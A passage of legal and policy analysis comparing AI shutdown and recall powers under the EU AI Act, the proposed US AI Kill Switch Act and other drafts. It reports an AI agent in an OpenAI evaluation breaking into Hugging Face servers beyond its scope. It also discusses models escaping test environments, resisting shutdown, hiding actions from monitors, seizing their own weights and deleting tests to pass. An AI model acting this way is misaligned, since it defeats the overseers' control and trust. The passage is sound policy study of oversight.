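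Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. That threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's, and there is no minimum training cost. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. The open-source exemptions do not cover Article 93, so the Commission can ask for a recall of any general-purpose model.

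Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and six months later researchers find that it can help design a pathogen. The Commission requests a recall. The company takes down its download page, asks other websites to remove their copies and writes to warn every business it knows is using the model. It can also ask cloud companies to pass the warning on to their customers.

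Some businesses would probably delete the model, because ignoring the warning could damage their reputations. A business that uses the model in a high-risk system could use the stop function. But the person designing the pathogen would ignore the letter, and the company might not know where to send it. A recall of open weights can therefore reduce accidents and slow the model's spread, but it does little against people who have already downloaded the model to misuse it.

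The company probably would not be fined just because copies survived. If a recall only has to aim at disabling the copies, a company that makes every reasonable effort has complied. A recital in the 2026 amendments, about a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, supports this reading. Under it, providers are expected to correct misuse only where the measures are reasonable for the system, considering "its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The recital treats providers that retain "effective control", for example through a web interface, as able to do more.

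The Commission might instead investigate whether the company should have published the weights. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective. A fine would then have to be based on something the company did wrong, such as releasing the weights without properly testing whether the model could help with biological weapons.

### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

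A fine-tuned copy may have a different provider from the original. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU limit is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. The two rules diverge for larger models. If the original was trained with 10^27 operations, a fine-tuner in the EU could use eleven times as much compute as SB 1047 allowed before becoming responsible for the result.

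If fine-tuning exceeds the limit, the Commission can direct a recall request to the fine-tuner, who at least controls its own copies. But almost all fine-tuning falls below the limit, and in those cases the fine-tuned copy has no new provider. The Commission could ask the original developer to recall it, but the developer could reply that the fine-tuned version is not its model, since Article 93 mentions only "the model" and the Act has no counterpart to SB 1047's "covered model derivative".

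The rules on high-risk systems cover part of this gap. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes open weights on clinical notes will use far less than one third of the computing used to train the original model. But if its product counts as a high-risk medical device, the supplier is the provider of that system and must arrange a stop function, however little fine-tuning it did.

### The Code of Practice

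The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed it.

The Code's safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may continue to develop, offer or use a model only while the risk stays within that level. If the risk becomes too high, or is likely to soon, the signatory must take suitable measures, including holding back the model, restricting its supply, withdrawing it or recalling it, as necessary.

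This commitment resembles the shutdown conditions that SB 1047 required in a developer's safety protocol, and it has the same weakness, since the company largely sets the conditions itself. But the commitment covers development and internal use, which a recall under Article 93 does not seem to reach. A signatory needs a way to withdraw a hosted model in order to keep its promise to do so, so the Code in effect calls for a shutdown capability without describing one.

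For open weights, the most useful part of the chapter covers the period before release. Its examples of safety measures include staged access, in which a developer first offers the model to vetted users instead of publishing the weights straight away. The Code lets developers choose other measures instead.

### Reach compared with SB 1047

SB 1047's final text covered copies "controlled by a developer", including those in training and testing. An EU recall instead covers copies that the developer has supplied to others. The two overlap for hosted models in public use. The table shows which copies each rule covers.

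| Copy | Article 14 stop function | Recall under Article 93 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer for customers | Only as part of a high-risk system | Yes, for users in the EU | Yes |
| The developer's own test copy | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Open weights in a company's high-risk system | Yes, the company can stop it | Probably, but the developer can only ask | No |
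| Open weights on a hobbyist's computer | No | Unclear, and the developer can only ask | No |
| Stolen weights | No | Probably not, as the developer never supplied them | No |

The EU does better than SB 1047 in the third row, because somebody with access to the machine has the means and a duty to stop it. SB 1047 does better in the second row, and recent events suggest that internal copies deserve more attention than they get in Article 93.

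### Use of the powers so far

By late November 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have asked any company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It had only requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

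The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's similar incidents soon became the main subject. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they covered external testing, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

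Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to these incidents, which is disputed. The models were in testing, and Article 3 excludes models used for research or development "before they are placed on the market". Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

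The Act's text supports the experts' view for a model that no customer has ever used. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale, such as the GPT model that the agent in the Hugging Face attack partly ran on, because the exclusion does not cover such a model just because its developer is also testing it.

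On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She added that formal investigations were possible.

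The Future Society, other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to move faster. Their open letter, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Of these, evaluations seem the most useful response to the summer's incidents, because inspectors with access to a developer's test environment might find the weak point before another agent does.

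## The federal AI Kill Switch Act and the power to order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a running model. The company would have to obey while it appealed. This would work faster than the European Commission's power to ask a developer to recall a model and fine it for refusing.

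The Secretary would act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks. The bill leaves many details to rules that CISA would have to write within 90 days of enactment and revisit every year.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives text applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets all of these conditions:

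- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A company that runs or offers the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a duty on developers, but under these conditions who trained the model does not matter. A cloud company that runs another company's model and sells access to it would need its own way to stop the model if it earned enough from the model. SB 1047 apparently did not cover such copies if the contract let the cloud company refuse to stop them. The federal bill would also cover a company that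 built a very large business on downloaded open weights.

The revenue condition works poorly for new models. Fable 5, for example, had no 2025 revenue because it came out in June 2026. If each model counts as a separate system, a company's first successful model could run for up to a year before any duty began. The gap is probably small for established companies, because the duty extends to "a covered technology of such covered entity". One older model with enough revenue would bring the company under the bill, and the duty would then seem to apply to all its large models, released or not.

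H.R. 9917 does not specify which date's prices apply to its cost condition. It refers only to the "prevailing market price", as the Secretary determines it, whereas SB 1047 used cloud prices at the start of training. If that means the current price, a model that took $150 million of computing would no longer be covered once prices had fallen by 40 percent, although it would be just as dangerous. The bill does avoid SB 1047's mistake about cheap fine-tuning, because the computing that went into the original model presumably still counts towards the development of a fine-tuned version, however little the fine-tuning cost.

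The Secretary must update the definitions of the company and the technology by rule, within 90 days and then annually. This lets the law keep up with the industry, but a later Secretary could also use it to exempt most companies without asking Congress.

### What a company would have to be able to do

The rules would require a company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
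- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shut the technology down

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. It also never mentions training, which SB 1047 included in a full shutdown. A model that misbehaved during training might therefore fall outside the duty.

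When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures, like the deployment corrections O'Brien and colleagues proposed. A company might slow a model down, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But after considering both, she could still require only an off switch.

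CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, but the binding rules would be due about three months earlier. Companies would be building their shutdown systems before seeing the government's advice on how to build them.

### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Leaving aside incidents during testing, the bill lists these:

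- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario", and its examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission.

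Only the kind of incident involving deaths or economic damage requires harm, so The Next Web's description of the bar as high, "at least on paper", fits only that kind. If a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, the agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended, and this alone seems to be enough. The company would have to report it within 15 days, and the Secretary could respond with an order.

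It makes sense to act before harm occurs, because a model that resists being switched off is a strong warning sign. But small failures of this kind may be common among agents that many people use every day. Congress could keep the early triggers and also require the incident to create a credible risk of serious harm.

The list covers human misuse of a model less well. If a terrorist uses a model to design a weapon, the model may be doing exactly what its user asked, and the Secretary might have to wait for the deaths or the damage before acting. The list also omits the theft of weights by a person.

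It is also doubtful whether the bill would have authorised the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A jailbroken model arguably behaves contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which is another of the bill's examples of lost control. But Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, probably in the kind of testing that the bill excludes. The bill would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again, so officials who could not meet its conditions could still use that less accountable route.

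### The order, the appeal and the penalties

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could range from suspending one account to completely shutting down a model, as long as it was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and the technical records of the model's operation, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then verify this, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

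The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend it, though the company could presumably ask.

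If a company used its full 48 hours and the Secretary never replied, a mistaken shutdown would have lasted a week by the time the silence counted as a refusal. The bill sets no expiry date for the order, no deadline for the court, and no conditions for a restart. Customers may lose more from a shutdown than the company does, but they cannot appeal it themselves.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, after notice and a hearing. A company that had never built a shutdown system could be fined up to $730 million a year without proof of harm, a far stronger incentive to build one than SB 1047 offered.

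A company that violates the emergency provisions could face fines of up to $20 million a day. If it earns $20 billion a year from a model, it takes in about $55 million a day, so fines alone might not be enough to make it comply. But the Secretary can also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to intervene, and few companies would defy a court order.

The exception for minor violations is badly drafted. It covers a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown system that fails in an emergency will usually fail because of a technical defect. Under a literal reading, a company whose switch did not work on the day of an order could take a month to repair it and owe nothing. The exception makes sense for a fault found in a drill, but it should not apply to emergency orders.

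### Copies outside the company's hands

A company that only publishes weights seems to fall outside the bill. It does not offer the model through a hosted service, and a download page is hardly a "similar mechanism", because in both of the bill's examples the user reaches a model that someone else is running. Such a company may also earn far less than $500 million from the model.

A company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights has a more serious problem, because once it is covered, it must be able to "shut down such technology", and the bill does not limit this to copies the company controls. Taken literally, the bill would require the company to be able to stop every downloaded copy, which it cannot do. The company could not then publish the weights of a commercially successful model without violating the law. Open-source developers made the same objection to SB 1047 in the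 spring of 2024.

A court might well read the bill more narrowly. The duty concerns technology "of such covered entity", which could mean only the copies that the company runs. Courts are also reluctant to assume that a legislature has required something impossible. But the bill separately requires a company to notify "each operator or user" of the technology, to the extent practicable. That wording suggests "such technology" can include copies that other people hold.

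The narrow reading seems better than the literal one, but Congress could settle the matter by limiting the duty to copies that the company runs or has a right to stop.

The Secretary could also change how the Act treats open-weight AI by rule. When she updates the definitions, one factor she must consider is how a company makes its weights available. She might use that factor to exempt open-weight models, or to cover companies that only publish weights. Congress should make a choice with such large consequences for open-weight AI in the statute rather than leave it to a rule that may change every year.

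The table applies the bill to different kinds of copies, on the narrow reading.

| Copy | Who would have to be able to stop it |
|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer for customers | The developer |
| Run by a partner cloud company that sells access | The partner, if it earned at least $500 million from the model |
| Unreleased model in the developer's own tests | The developer, if another of its models brings it under the bill |
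| Downloaded weights behind a very large commercial service | The company that runs the service, once it meets the revenue condition |
| Downloaded weights at a start-up or on a hobbyist's computer | Nobody |
| Stolen weights | Nobody, unless the thief runs a very large business |

A cloud company that only rents out servers does not normally operate the models on them, so the Secretary could probably not order it to stop a dangerous model that a start-up had downloaded and was running on its machines. SB 1047's section on computing clusters at least required some of these companies to be able to stop such a model.

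### The July incident under the bill's own terms

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The attack is therefore very unlikely to have shaped the text, though it may have hastened the bill's introduction. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reported that Lieu and Moran had proposed the bill in response to the disclosure. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason, which fits the dates better.

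This may explain why the bill fits the attack so poorly. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began during an internal OpenAI evaluation. Broadband Breakfast pointed out this mismatch. It also said that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while one of the models was unreleased. The second point is probably wrong, because the bill uses offers to third parties to decide which companies it covers, not which of their systems.

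The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and an agent that has broken into another company's servers has left any such environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test that went wrong. The Secretary could answer that the test did not include Hugging Face's production database, so the break-in happened outside it. The Secretary's reading is more sensible, and Congressman Ted Lieu evidently shares it, since he promoted the bill as a response to a model that had "escaped its guardrails".

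Even then, she would have had to show that the agents pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), described the system as one that "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had told the models to look for ways to exploit software, but it had not told them to take test solutions from another company, and it said they had gone beyond the intended scope of the evaluation.

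An order would have come too late in any case. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the 15-day deadline to tell the government would have fallen on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. The reporting deadline for an emergency power should be much shorter, perhaps 24 hours when a model has entered someone else's systems. The drafters should also limit the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

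### Arguments for the bill and against it

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport, and that companies have no legal obligation to be able to shut it down. Moran presents the bill as stewardship, not opposition to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed it as a way to keep "a foot ready at the brake".

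The events of June provide a better argument for the bill. The government has already shown that it can take a model offline, and Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarised Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when it should. Krikorian objected that in June there was no published threshold, technical finding or independent review. H.R. 9917 would list triggers, require a report to Congress and involve a court, but it would not provide a public explanation because it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure laws.

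Thierer's main objection is that a mandatory switch would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and stopping there instead of competing to be safer. This can happen, especially if a company passes a shutdown inspection and then neglects to monitor what its models are doing. But a company that would do only the minimum under this bill has no reason to do more without it.

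Reason also compares AI to commercial drones, arguing that years of approvals held the American industry back while China came to dominate the market. The comparison is weak, because H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company releases a model. Thierer's point that American law does not govern Chinese systems is stronger. TechRadar's *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'* reports that the British government gave a similar reason for rejecting a statutory kill switch, saying that blocking a model at home would not prevent its misuse elsewhere. That objection matters less for a country whose own companies host the models, but an American order would not stop a foreign model with the same capabilities.

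Misuse of the power is a more serious worry. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared that government control over the internet could threaten speech. Thierer calls a mandated switch over a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abuses it. The Secretary needs a covered incident to issue an order and must act proportionately, but a minor malfunction could count as an incident. The order may then suspend any "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the company's terms of service. An official might use this provision to stop people from writing things the official dislikes with a model. Congress should leave companies to enforce their own terms of service.

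Krikorian was concerned about the people who use these models for defence. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found in a single release of the browser. Across 281 open-source projects, Anthropic counted 1,596 disclosed flaws by late May, of which developers had patched 97. Since patching lags so far behind discovery, a short suspension might harm defenders less than the 271 fixes suggest, but a suspension during an attack would harm them far more. The bill would let the Secretary block some users and leave defenders' access in place, but does not require her to consider them.

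Some critics think the bill addresses the wrong stage. SC Media's *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* argues that the model has already acted by the time anyone uses the switch, and that the real failure is giving agents too much access. This criticism fits the July attack well. It supports requiring better access controls and logs alongside a switch, but H.R. 9917 requires neither in advance. A company must preserve its technical records after an order, but those records may be incomplete if it did not keep logs beforehand.

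In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke calls a universal switch "near impossible" and compares it to shutting down the internet. He is right about a universal switch, but on the narrow reading, the bill would require each company to be able to stop only its own systems.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned in October that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 clearly gives the decision to the Secretary. It is much less clear about what she can shut off, because it does not define a shutdown or limit which copies an order can reach. The bill lists the circumstances that justify an order, but the loss-of-control item is so broad that the limit on when she can use it depends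 mostly on the word "proportionate".

### Whether a judge should decide first

Anthropic, which received the June order, has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which no official or federal agency could halt a model alone. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a report by Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a halt. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls.

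Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to obtain, and its draft would apparently rule out a repeat of the June order. Requiring a judge is still reasonable, since courts can act within hours when they have to. The threshold is more questionable, because an agent that had broken into one company and was moving on to others might not meet it until very late.

The draft has some advantages over H.R. 9917. It covers danger before any harm occurs, including danger from misuse, and would require independent evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that Anthropic's underlying framework covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they earn little, so it would cover a company whose first model is new. But the law firm stresses that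 the draft is early and private.

Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model for three days and requiring a judge to approve anything longer. A mistaken shutdown would then last days instead of weeks, and the Secretary could still act during an attack without waiting for a hearing.

### The Senate's proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that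 analyses prescriptions, and suggested a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

A more ambitious draft came from talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms, which Reuters had learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

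A power to block release would be more useful for open weights than anything in H.R. 9917. Its effect would depend on who tests the models and how well, which was the main point of dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear how many of the duties in California, New York and Illinois would survive.

The three proposals differ mainly in who decides, and when:

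| | H.R. 9917 | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government; its exact powers were undecided |
| Condition | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent danger of very large harm | The government judges the model unsafe |
| Power to block a release | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
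| Role of the courts | Review after the order | Decision before the order | Review if the company challenges the decision |
| State AI laws | Overrides only disclosure laws, for information companies submit | Overrides some | Overrides them, extent unclear |

### Status in early December 2026

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the Senate talks the most likely route to a law that year, despite disputes over how far to go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. In late November, Cruz hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

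H.R. 9917 was still in committee, but its sponsors had gained influence. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Moran had become a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill will still normally need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and then President Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI law, including mandatory kill switches, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. If Lieu and Moran have to reintroduce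 H.R. 9917, they can correct the text first.
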